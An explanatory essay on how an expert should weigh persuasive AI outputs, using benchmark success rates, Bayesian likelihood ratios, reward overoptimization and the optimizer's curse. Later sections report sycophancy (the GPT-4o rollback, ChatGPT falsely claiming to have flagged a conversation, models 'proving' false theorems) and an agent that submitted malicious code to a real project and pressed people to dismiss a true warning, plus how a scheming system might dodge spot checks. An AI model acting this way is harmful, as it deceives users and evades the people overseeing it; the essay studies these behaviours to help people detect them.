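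Abouzaid and colleagues planned a third round, with a similar process, for August to October 2026. A score out of ten can mislead someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer. Suppose a system declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. It would score 30%, but 60% of the answers it gave would be correct, and someone reading one of those answers needs the 60% figure.

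### How fast the rate moves

First Proof is a poor guide to how fast models improve, because each round uses new problems. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, published in September 2026, makes progress easier to track because its problems stay the same. Bloom chose what he considered the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open in August. They make up 68 conjectures, which models must prove or disprove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

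GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Four other models, including the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. In further attempts, often with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000. It solved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three, so a single attempt may not show whether a model can solve a given problem.

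By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark. An opinion of AI mathematics that an expert formed in August would have been badly out of date by November.

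But the figure of 17 out of 68 adds up everyone's efforts and leaves out most of the failures, so it isn't a success rate for any system. Astra's 3% is how often the model found an answer. The benchmark accepted only proofs that passed the computer's check, and the 66 unsuccessful attempts ran out of money without producing one. That rate could be very low even for a system whose claims were nearly always right. Someone who already has an answer, such as the chemist or a person reading a proof, needs to know how often such answers are correct.

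### What makes a rate misleading

Results vary widely across the fully counted batches. The table also includes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for computer-checked proofs. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the system's results on Erdős problems and on conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. The last column is a standard 95% interval, which accounts for chance but not for any other difference between the batches.

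| Batch | Successes | Rate | Range allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 13 of 200 answers | 6.5% | 3.5% to 11% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 9 of 353 statements | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, number sequences | 44 of 492 conjectures | 9% | 7% to 12% |
| First Proof round two, best system | 6 of 10 problems | 60% | 26% to 88% |

| GPT-6 Astra, hardest Erdős problems | 2 of 68 conjectures | 3% | 0.4% to 10% |

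Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of problems. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, whereas Bloom chose his 68 for their difficulty. First Proof's organisers excluded problems that were too easy for models, but they also guaranteed that every question had a short answer, which an open problem or an untried reaction may not have. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) samples conjectures at random, which suits readers interested in typical questions rather than famous ones.

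One model's success rate may also be a poor guide to another's. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took the same test in June. ProofCouncil relied largely on ChatGPT's answers but did better because it had other models vet and improve them. A chemist who uses the plain chatbot could therefore overestimate its accuracy by relying on the score of a system built around it.

A success rate that leaves out unreported attempts is usually too high. If a company tries 500 problems and publishes only the 20 that worked, all 20 may be correct, but a reader who takes them as typical will greatly overestimate the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Counting published claims doesn't solve this. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists open problems that AI-assisted papers claim to have settled, and presents the list as evidence of what people claim rather than as a definitive count of what AI has solved.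 Closer inspection can also lower the count. AlphaProof Nexus's nine Erdős statements came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those unambiguously resolved.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) decline to estimate a field-wide success rate from the mathematical research cases they survey in *From Solvers to Research*. Estimating one is even harder in fields like chemistry, where somebody has to run the reaction to check a proposal. Chemists naturally run the proposals they like best, so a laboratory's record of AI suggestions that worked mostly describes the ones its chemists already found plausible and is little evidence about the strange ones. If people grade the proposals on paper instead, the rate partly measures how good the proposals sound.

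### Choosing a rate for the impossible reaction

The chemist has no graded set of AI proposals for reactions that the textbooks rule out. She can still get a usable estimate by starting from the most similar graded sets and writing down each adjustment she makes.

She first decides that an output counts as right if it gives a usable yield under the stated conditions. Then she takes DeepMind's 6.5% as her starting point. It is the closest match because it covers written arguments on questions that people thought were open, screened only by the system that wrote them. She doesn't know whether her system checked its own work, but she assumes it did. First Proof's 60% would be a poor starting point because nobody has assured her that the reaction is possible.

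Next she adjusts for the differences. Her system is about a year newer than Aletheia, and the rate at which Bloom's 68 conjectures are being resolved suggests that a year matters a great deal, so she multiplies by four and gets 26%. She halves that to 13% because the claim contradicts accepted chemistry instead of filling a gap in it. Finally, she cuts the estimate by a quarter, to just under 10%, because her system can't run the reaction, whereas a mathematical system can check every line of its own argument.

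The multipliers are guesses, and another chemist might reasonably end up at 3% or 25%. But written guesses are easier to argue with than a general feeling that AI is brilliant or useless. If she would make the same decision at 3% as at 25%, she doesn't need a more exact figure.

None of the adjustments depends on how good the ten pages are, because if she raised the base rate for an argument that impressed her and then updated on the argument as well, she would count it twice. Since she has already read it, she might describe the case in two sentences to a colleague who hasn't (a recent chat model, a reaction that is impossible according to the textbooks, no test yet) and ask how often such outputs prove right.

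Later she can replace the guesses with her own results, provided she tests some proposals chosen at random and not only her favourites. Even 20 tests would help, because if all of them failed, she could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 14%. Until then she assumes a base rate of 10%, meaning that before weighing the argument, she expects about one in ten proposals like this to work.

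## Work out what being convinced is worth

Before weighing the argument, the chemist expects about one in ten proposals like hers to work. She has read the ten pages twice, found no flaw and ended up more or less convinced. How much this should raise her estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which true claims of this kind convince her divided by the rate at which false ones do.

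Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in odds:

odds after being convinced = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose true claims convince her 80% of the time and false ones 30%. The likelihood ratio is 80/30, or about 2.7, so once she is convinced, the odds become 2.7 to 9, a probability of about 23%.

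The same calculation is easier to follow with counts of proposals. Out of 1,000 proposals like hers, 100 work and 900 don't. She finds 80 of the working ones convincing, and 270 of the others. Only 80 of the 350 proposals that convince her work, or 23%, so the reaction probably doesn't work even though she is convinced.

Now suppose that training on approval raises the share of false claims that convince her from 30% to 48% and changes nothing else. Then 432 of the 900 bad proposals convince her, and the 80 good ones that convince her make up only 16% of all the proposals that do. The table gives other cases, all with a base rate of 10% and true claims that convince her 80% of the time.

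| False claims that convince her | Likelihood ratio | Chance it works if she is convinced | Chance it works if she isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10 | 53% | 2% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 23% | 3% |
| 48% | 1.7 | 16% | 4% |
| 80% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 9% | 18% |

If the ratio is 1, her being convinced is no evidence for the claim, because she would have been convinced just as often if it were false. Her conviction is worth less than usual if the ratio falls, for example from 2.7 to 1.7, but it counts against the output only if the ratio is below 1.

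Anyone who thinks they believe the stronger claim can check using the last column. The chances in the two cases must average out to the base rate, so if being convinced lowers an expert's estimate, being unconvinced must raise it. A chemist who sees a brilliant argument for an impossible reaction as a bad sign should be slightly encouraged by a clumsy one. If she distrusts both, she has a lower base rate than she has admitted and doesn't believe the stronger claim.

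### Where the rates come from

The 30% and 48% are rounded from the programming half of the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The 80% is a guess, probably a generous one. According to Chandna and colleagues, the starting model got about 35% of the programs right. Combined with the evaluators' error rates, this implies that the evaluators approved roughly 65% of the correct programs before the training and 58% after. The likelihood ratio would then have fallen from about 2.2 to 1.2, and a ratio of 1.2 would take the chemist only from 10% to 12%. This calculation is rough because Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance only on problems the model got wrong both times.

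Treating conviction as a yes or no is also a simplification. Each degree of conviction has its own ratio, and she might hope that feeling certain is much better evidence than feeling fairly persuaded. Wen and colleagues' results are discouraging on this point. After the training, evaluators in the reading task endorsed more wrong answers with 100% confidence. The programmers mostly moved to 75% instead, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. (The pay scheme discouraged evaluators from answering that they were unsure, so these percentages aren't reliable as probabilities.)

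### When a good case counts against a claim

Training on approval should improve a model's arguments for true claims as well as false ones. If both improved until the chemist accepted every claim, the ratio would fall to 1 and stay there. It can fall below 1 only if something keeps the true claims from becoming as convincing as the false ones.

Real discoveries often have gaps, such as an energy estimate that looks wrong, whereas someone inventing a false account can supply whatever a chemist would look for. Discoveries that follow neatly from well-known chemistry have probably been made already, so those that remain may be untidy. Suppose that for these reasons true claims convince her 40% of the time and false ones 60%. Her estimate that a claim is true then falls from 10% to 7% if she is convinced, and rises to 14% if she isn't.

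But a ratio below 1 requires the system to leave those gaps in. A system that has learned to hide the weak points of false arguments will probably hide those of true arguments too, so a ratio below 1 is less likely when all outputs come from one system with one style of explanation.

It is more likely when the outputs come from different sources. Suppose the chemist receives 100 unlabelled proposals from each of two systems. Developers trained one system on verified results, and 40 of its proposals work, but it explains them badly. She finds 8 of those 40 convincing, and 3 of the 60 that fail. Developers trained the other system on approval, and only 5 of its proposals work. She finds 4 of those 5 convincing, and 57 of the 95 that fail. Altogether, 72 proposals convince her, and 12 of those (17%) work. Of the 128 that don't convince her, 33 (26%) work. Her being convinced is therefore evidence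 against a proposal in the mixed pile, even though it is evidence in favour within each system's output. If she finds out which system wrote each proposal, the stronger claim no longer holds.

There is also some evidence of a ratio below 1 within a single system. In one version of Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators made errors 58.5% of the time after the model was trained, and the model was right about half the time. If evaluators had endorsed right and wrong answers equally often, their error rate would have been about 50%. They must therefore have endorsed wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones, which gives a ratio of roughly 0.7. The same calculation gives a ratio just above 1 for the version with the general reward model.

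The 0.7 deserves little weight because it comes from the set-up with the missing story. The evidence for the weaker claim is much better than the evidence for the stronger one, which consists of one seriously flawed experiment and a plausible argument about gaps. A sensible default for the ten pages is therefore a ratio somewhat above 1.

### Why unfamiliar territory is worse

So far the chemist has judged one proposal. In practice, she or the system will often have picked it from many, and then the noise in her judgment matters a great deal.

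Suppose her score for an output is its true quality plus an error. Quality averages zero across outputs and has a variance of 1. Her errors also average zero, so she isn't biased, and they don't depend on quality. Their variance is 0.25 in familiar territory, where she knows what a wrong number looks like, and 4 in unfamiliar territory, where she lacks her usual cross-checks.

To estimate quality from a score, she should shrink the score towards the average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the case where quality and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). With averages of zero, it reduces to

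expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The multiplier is 1/1.25 = 0.8 in familiar territory and 1/5 = 0.2 in unfamiliar territory.

Now she scores 100 outputs of each kind and looks at the best. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Her scores have a standard deviation of about 1.12 in familiar territory and 2.24 in unfamiliar territory, which gives these results:

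| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of her errors | 0.25 | 4 |
| Best score out of 100 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Multiplier | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected quality of that output | 2.2 | 1.1 |

If she picks the output with the top score, she gets the unfamiliar one, which is on average half as good as the best familiar output even though it impresses her twice as much. An unfamiliar output would need a score of about 11 to be as good on average as the best familiar one, and she would have to search through roughly two million unfamiliar outputs to expect a score that high.

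The example favors strange outputs by assuming they are as good on average as ordinary ones. If their average is lower, as it probably is for reactions that contradict the textbooks, she should shrink their scores towards that lower average. But she doesn't have to avoid strange outputs altogether, as long as she shrinks the scores before comparing them. The best strange output is still well above average, and its expected quality would double if she could reduce the variance of her errors on strange outputs to 0.25.

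### The optimizer's curse

The loss in that example came from choosing the highest of many noisy scores, without any training on approval or attempt to persuade anyone. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

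The disappointment is smaller when the options actually differ in value, because the best one is then more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced some wrong numbers in one of the paper's figures, didn't change that finding. The effect is also common outside business. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses it to explain why second dates tend to be less exciting than first ones.

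Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink estimates by Bayesian methods, which they regard as disciplined skepticism. This suits the chemist, because the amount of skepticism depends on how noisy the estimate is and no option is ruled out in advance. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes an earlier paper by the blogger that independently reached much the same result. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a newer shrinkage method at Meta and report that it reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when the data departed substantially from its assumptions.

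Because of the curse, the chemist's ten pages would probably disappoint her if somebody chose them as the best of many drafts, even if their author had never been given human ratings. She needs to know roughly how many drafts there were and how noisy the ranking was.

### When more optimization makes the output worse

In the normal model, a higher score is always a better sign, though less so than it appears. Gao and colleagues found that a higher score can also be a worse sign. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. Then they optimized a language model against the smaller ones, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n).

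At first the true score rose along with the imitation's score. Then it levelled off and fell, while the imitation's score went on rising. For best-of-n, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the language model normally produces, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve starts at zero, peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Beyond that point, the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d in the formula.

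The shrinkage formula can't produce a decline like this. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. A reward model learns which features go with good answers in its training examples. If longer answers were always better in those examples, it will also give high scores to answers that are far too long. Optimization produces outputs unlike the examples, and such rules no longer hold for them. An expert's sense of a good argument has a similar weakness, because she developed that sense from ordinary chemistry. A detailed mechanism is a good sign in a paper about a known type of reaction, but it may mean very little for a reaction at a pressure that nobody uses.

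The experiment doesn't cover everything that worries the chemist. It measures the gap between a reward model and its source of ratings, but not the gap between people's ratings and the truth. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in training methods that use people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fit these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the truth. Correcting for the length of answers didn't help and may have made things worse.

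Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of rating data matters. They prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the amount of optimization (the square of d), M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The gain is therefore limited by either the optimization or the data, whichever gives the smaller number. Once the data are the limit, further optimization can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

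They tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. The predicted curve fitted well, although for the smallest imitation they couldn't distinguish it statistically from a plain logarithm. On either curve, the returns from extra data diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to choosing among random draws from a normal distribution using noisy feedback, as the chemist did with her 100 outputs.

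The p in the formula matters most for strange questions. With 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling is about 4.2 standard deviations if one possible answer in 100 is relevant, but only about 2 if one in 100,000 is. Hardly any rated answers can have been relevant to a reaction that the textbooks rule out, so training on ratings probably did little to make her system's answer more accurate.

### Rare but enormous errors

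Huge errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out what happens if errors instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common, as they are in stock market returns.

As a crude example, suppose the chemist judges familiar outputs as before, but one output in 1,000 contains a mistake persuasive enough to add 10 to her score. An output that scores 3 almost certainly doesn't contain the mistake, so its expected quality is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4. An output that scores 10 almost certainly does, because ordinary quality and ordinary error would practically never add up to 10. After subtracting the 10 points the mistake added, its expected quality is zero. She should therefore prefer the output that impressed her less, so the stronger claim holds here too, but only for extreme scores.

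Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. If error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, and quality has a sufficiently thinner tail, then as the required score rises, the average quality of the outputs that reach it falls back to the average of all outputs. If error is independent of quality but has a sufficiently thin tail, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs keeps rising. They also show that the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model doesn't prevent the first outcome, because when reward is heavy-tailed, a model can gain an enormous reward from rare extreme outputs while hardly drifting.

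They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were close to normally distributed, and they found nothing dramatic when they deliberately searched for high-scoring text. But they couldn't search everything, and they doubt that error is independent of quality.

Thin-tailed errors aren't enough if they depend on the output's quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge whose scores are perfectly accurate for very good and very bad outputs, and noisy only for middling ones. The errors average zero and have thin tails, but the outputs with the highest scores are nearly all middling ones with errors in their favor, because exceptional quality is rarer than a large error. An expert who is reliable about ordinary work but erratic about anything exotic could have much the same problem.

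Nobody seems to have measured how often experts make extreme errors, and how often a reward model makes them is a poor guide. It seems plausible that experts mostly make small mistakes but are occasionally completely fooled by a beautiful argument. If so, the chemist should be more suspicious of the most impressive case she has seen in years than of a merely good one.

### Inspecting the argument

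An obvious objection is that the chemist can read the argument, check its steps and look up the references, so she needn't treat her conviction as a bare signal with a likelihood ratio. If every step of a proof follows from the one before and she already knows the premises are true, then the conclusion is true, regardless of how the system chose the proof or whose approval it was optimizing for.

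This is right for arguments that she can check completely. Inspection reduces how often false claims survive. If it cuts that rate from 30% to 3%, and 80% of true claims still survive, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule rises from 2.7 to about 27, and a claim that survives raises her estimate from 10% to 75%.

One step in the argument she is checking involves an intermediate that nobody has observed, so she can't check it properly. Suppose the argument has ten steps, and every false argument contains one false step. She catches 95% of the errors in the nine familiar steps but only half of those in the unfamiliar one. If errors were equally likely in every step, only 9.5% of false arguments would get past her, and finding no error would raise her estimate that the claim is true from 10% to 48%. But if the error is always in the unfamiliar step, half of false arguments get past her, and her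 estimate rises only to 15%, because checking the other nine steps gains her almost nothing. The 15% figure is more realistic, since training on approval favours errors that people like her don't find.

Inspection is also less useful for arguments from evidence than for proofs. A valid proof stays valid when premises are added, but a single extra fact can overturn a conclusion drawn from evidence, and the system may have left that fact out.

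She can update on particular facts in the argument rather than on how persuasive it is. Suppose the ten pages cite an old experiment that detected a similar intermediate in a related compound, and she reads the paper and finds it sound. That is real evidence, which she might never have found herself. Since the system was looking for support, she should ask how likely it would have been to find something equally good if the reaction didn't work. The discovery means little if thousands of papers describe vaguely similar compounds, because the system would nearly always have found a supportive one. It means a good deal more if only three papers could have been relevant and all three support the reaction.

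## Consider how flattery and deception would use your openness

A convincing falsehood can come from honest error, sycophancy or scheming. An honest error would appear no matter who asked. A sycophantic answer depends on what the reader seems to want. A scheming system's answer depends on what the system is trying to achieve, and probably on whether it expects anyone to check.

A chemist usually can't tell from a single wrong energy estimate whether the AI made a mistake, was trying to please her or was carrying out a plan to deceive her. She can learn more by changing the question and seeing how the answers change.

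### Honest error

An AI's honest error can give an open-minded expert an idea that is interesting but wrong. The blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* describes a probable case. Physics Letters B published a paper based on an idea from GPT-5, and the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim looked into it for a while and concluded that it was nonsense. His conclusion is disputed, but if he is right, the paper got past the referees because it looked technically correct, without any flattery or hidden aim.

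Honest errors tend to occur where the system's knowledge is limited, as in the hard steps that the First Proof systems hurried over. They may also vary between attempts, so a system that guessed an energy value may well guess a different one when the chemist asks again.

Ordinary skepticism works best against this kind of falsehood. If she checks strange claims more carefully than familiar ones, she will catch more errors, because strange claims are wrong more often and her scrutiny doesn't cause the errors to shift into familiar claims. As usual with skepticism, she will also reject some claims that are true.

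### Flattery mostly agrees with the expert

A sycophantic system will usually repeat the chemist's own view back to her. If she says that the reaction is obviously impossible, it will tend to agree, and if the reaction in fact works, the flattery has led her to reject it wrongly. If she has an odd idea of her own, the system will praise it. A rule of distrusting strange outputs probably wouldn't help in either case, because the first answer is conventional and the second won't feel strange to her, since the idea was hers.

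In April 2025 OpenAI released a model like this by mistake. The company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the updated model praised virtually any idea users shared. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

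OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Williams and colleagues had found much the same danger with simulated users a few months earlier. The updated model validated people's doubts as well as flattering them, so a skeptic could have come away feeling as vindicated as an enthusiast.

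The chemist can learn more from OpenAI's review before the release than from the cause of the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, which might have confirmed their impression. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. In this case, the experts' vague unease was better evidence than the test results and the users' approval. But the testers had an advantage over the chemist because they presumably weren't hoping for a particular answer.

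OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's conversations with the model develop over time. Flattery can have a much greater effect over weeks of conversation than in one answer. Hill and Freedman (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, describe Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter who spent nearly 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break encryption and make levitation possible. He kept asking whether it was real, and ChatGPT always reassured him. His health, work and family life suffered, and he contacted cybersecurity agencies about his discovery. He finally stopped believing in it with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

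Nolan (2025), in the Chinese edition of Fortune, reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Brooks is now suing the company. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) starts the story on 6 May, about a week after OpenAI began withdrawing the faulty update, so the update can't be the whole explanation.

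This is a single extreme case that reached the newspapers because it went so badly. Brooks also wasn't a mathematician, so the theory only had to convince a layperson. But he repeatedly asked the right question. His mistake was to keep asking the same system in the same conversation, where further reassurances added almost nothing to the first.

### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematicians can measure this behaviour fairly precisely by asking a model to prove a statement they know to be false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) did this with 504 problems from that year's mathematics competitions. A language model altered each one so that it became false but still looked plausible, and a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the results. For instance, one original problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered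 version asks for a proof that it has none.

GPT-5 did best of the ten models, and it still "proved" 29% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70%.

Some of this is probably simple error, since a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to detect that the statement is false. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 48% of the false versions when it had failed to solve the original problem, and 22% when it had solved it. The 22% looks more like sycophancy, because the model could apparently do the mathematics but accepted the false statement anyway.

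Petrov and colleagues also edited some conversations so that the false theorem seemed to be the model's own suggestion, and the failure rate rose by up to 16 percentage points. The models seem to have deferred to whatever was already assumed in the conversation, not only to the user. That is a problem for anyone who asks a system for an idea and then asks the same system to confirm it.

Telling models to check the statement first helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34 points. But most of the gains came from models that proved the true theorem instead, without mentioning that the original was wrong. An answer like that could also mislead a chemist, who might get a sound argument for a milder reaction and think it covered hers.

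*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a harder version of the test, with 87 false statements adapted from the abstracts of recent research papers. A model failed if it claimed to have a proof. As evidence that a statement is true, such a claim has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 divided by the share of false statements the model claimed to prove. The ratio would reach this maximum only if the model also claimed to prove every true statement. The last column applies the maximum to an idea that starts with a 10% chance of being right.

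| Model | False statements it claimed to prove | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest chance after a claimed proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3% | 3.5 | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5% | 1.05 | 10% |

A claimed proof from Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore almost worthless until somebody read it. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 suggests that these figures can change quickly. Clear writing was not a reliable sign of a correct proof either. Human graders in a separate competition found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than other models', yet the model produced supposed proofs of most of the false statements.

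If the chemist asks her system to show that the route works, she has set it much the same task. To check for flattery, she can open two new chats and ask in each whether the route works, saying in one that she hopes so and in the other that she suspects it is nonsense. She should switch off the system's memory of earlier chats, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. If the verdict changes to match her stated opinion, she should ignore the verdict. If it stays the same, flattery is less likely, but the system may be wrong both times.

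So skepticism protects her against sycophancy if she applies it to the answers she likes. That is harder than being skeptical about strange answers, because an answer she likes doesn't prompt her to look for a mistake.

### A scheming system can look conventional

If a scheming system has learned that experts distrust strange outputs, it has a good reason to avoid producing them. It can present a harmful recommendation to the chemist as a routine change of supplier or a small update to the lab's software, rather than as a discovery. She will then give it the brief look she gives everything routine.

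This is a serious objection to treating strangeness as the warning sign. If an expert checks strange claims more carefully, honest errors won't shift in response, but a scheming system can move the harm into the claims she checks less carefully.

Suppose her lab checks every strange proposal and a random one in 20 of the ordinary ones, and a scheming system slips in ten harmful proposals over a year, all of them ordinary in appearance. The chance that the lab checks even one of the ten is about 40%. If it checked one in five ordinary proposals instead, the chance would be 89%. The selection has to be random, because then the system can't avoid a check by looking dull. (This also assumes that a check would reveal the harm, which is optimistic.)

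A scheming system could also use her distrust to get a true warning dismissed. Suppose a colleague's AI tool warns that the mixture may become unstable at high pressure, a claim about as unconventional as the reaction itself. The chemist's own system could correctly point out that AI tools raise a lot of odd alarms, and if she has a blanket rule against strange AI claims, she will ignore this one. She would do better to compare the consequences of each mistake, since looking into a false alarm might take an afternoon, while ignoring a true one could put someone in hospital. But she should check the warning rather than simply obey it, because a scheming system could also raise false alarms about good ideas.

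### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get a true warning dismissed. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise when one of its agents went beyond the task. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. It then pressed the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

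Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, had publicly warned that the code was malicious. He told Reuters, in a story NDTV published as *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, that the agent's counterarguments made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He asked another AI, Anthropic's Claude, which supported him, and he stood by the warning. The maintainer eventually agreed and rejected the code for security reasons.

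Demir was willing to consider that he might be wrong, which is normally a virtue in an expert but nearly worked against him here. A rule of distrusting unconventional outputs wouldn't have helped, because the agent was offering a supposedly harmless update. It helped that people looked at the code itself. AISI also mentions a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment.

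AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These numbers don't show how often such actions happen in ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs the instructions also wrongly implied that the agent couldn't solve the task within its limits. AISI found no resulting harm, but it can't yet say how far the agent believed the situation was real.

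The agent was trying to complete the task AISI had set, using means nobody had authorised. It had no hidden aim of its own, so this wasn't scheming in the strict sense either, but that distinction would have mattered little to the maintainer. The incident is fairly good evidence that a recent model can try to deceive real people in pursuit of a goal, and a model with a hidden aim could presumably do the same.

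Scheming is hard to detect because a system that is good at it will mostly give good advice. The most useful sign is probably how the system reacts to a proposed check. Someone proposing a harmless update loses very little if it is tested first, so if the system presses the expert to accept a proposal before a test, or focuses on discrediting whoever raised the doubt, that counts against the proposal. The expert might also notice that the system's advice on quite different questions keeps leading to the same recommendation, such as wider access to the lab's computers.

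### Whether openness is a security weakness

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has imagined systems that take any conclusion and any target audience and produce the most convincing argument for that audience. In almost any discussion, people would then risk having someone else's software change their values. Taking arguments at face value would be a security weakness rather than a way to learn. Some people draw the more drastic conclusion that it might then make sense to dismiss elaborate arguments unheard and go by whether the speaker seems to be a friend.

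Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has described a milder version of this. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve with them, leaving people somewhat but not dramatically worse at working out the truth together. He still thought this mattered a lot, because a society that reasons a little worse is slower to notice its other problems.

One reply is that AI systems will be in much the same position as biased human advisers. Governments have always relied on technical experts who exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political preferences. These experts have real influence, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but they haven't ended up controlling the people they advise.

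The reply depends on conditions that hold for most human advice. The person being advised roughly understands the subject, can hear from rival advisers, and has a safe option if they can't decide. AI systems could weaken each of these conditions. A single system might advise thousands of decision-makers at once, and might also summarise the documents and messages through which they would have heard the other side. It would probably also be right most of the time, so people would learn not to ignore it.

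The chemist is still in the position that the reply describes. She can ask a colleague down the corridor, and if she does nothing, the worst outcome is that she goes on using the expensive route. She has no need to stop listening to arguments. Her position would be much weaker if the system that proposed the reaction also searched the literature for her, wrote the risk assessment and summarised her colleagues' objections. So she should worry less about how eloquent the system is than about how many of her other sources of information pass through it. (How well experts resist a persuasive argument is also something that researchers can test.)

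### When to take extra care

High stakes, outputs that are hard to check, and criteria supplied by the AI itself are better reasons for extra care than strangeness. Strangeness still matters, but it is a poor guide to when extra care is needed, because sycophancy and scheming can both produce ordinary outputs.

High stakes matter partly because mistakes do more harm. They also matter because a scheming system has little to gain by lying about something trivial, so its record on trivial questions is weak evidence of how it will behave when a lot depends on the answer. Difficulty of checking matters because it lets falsehoods survive, whatever their source.

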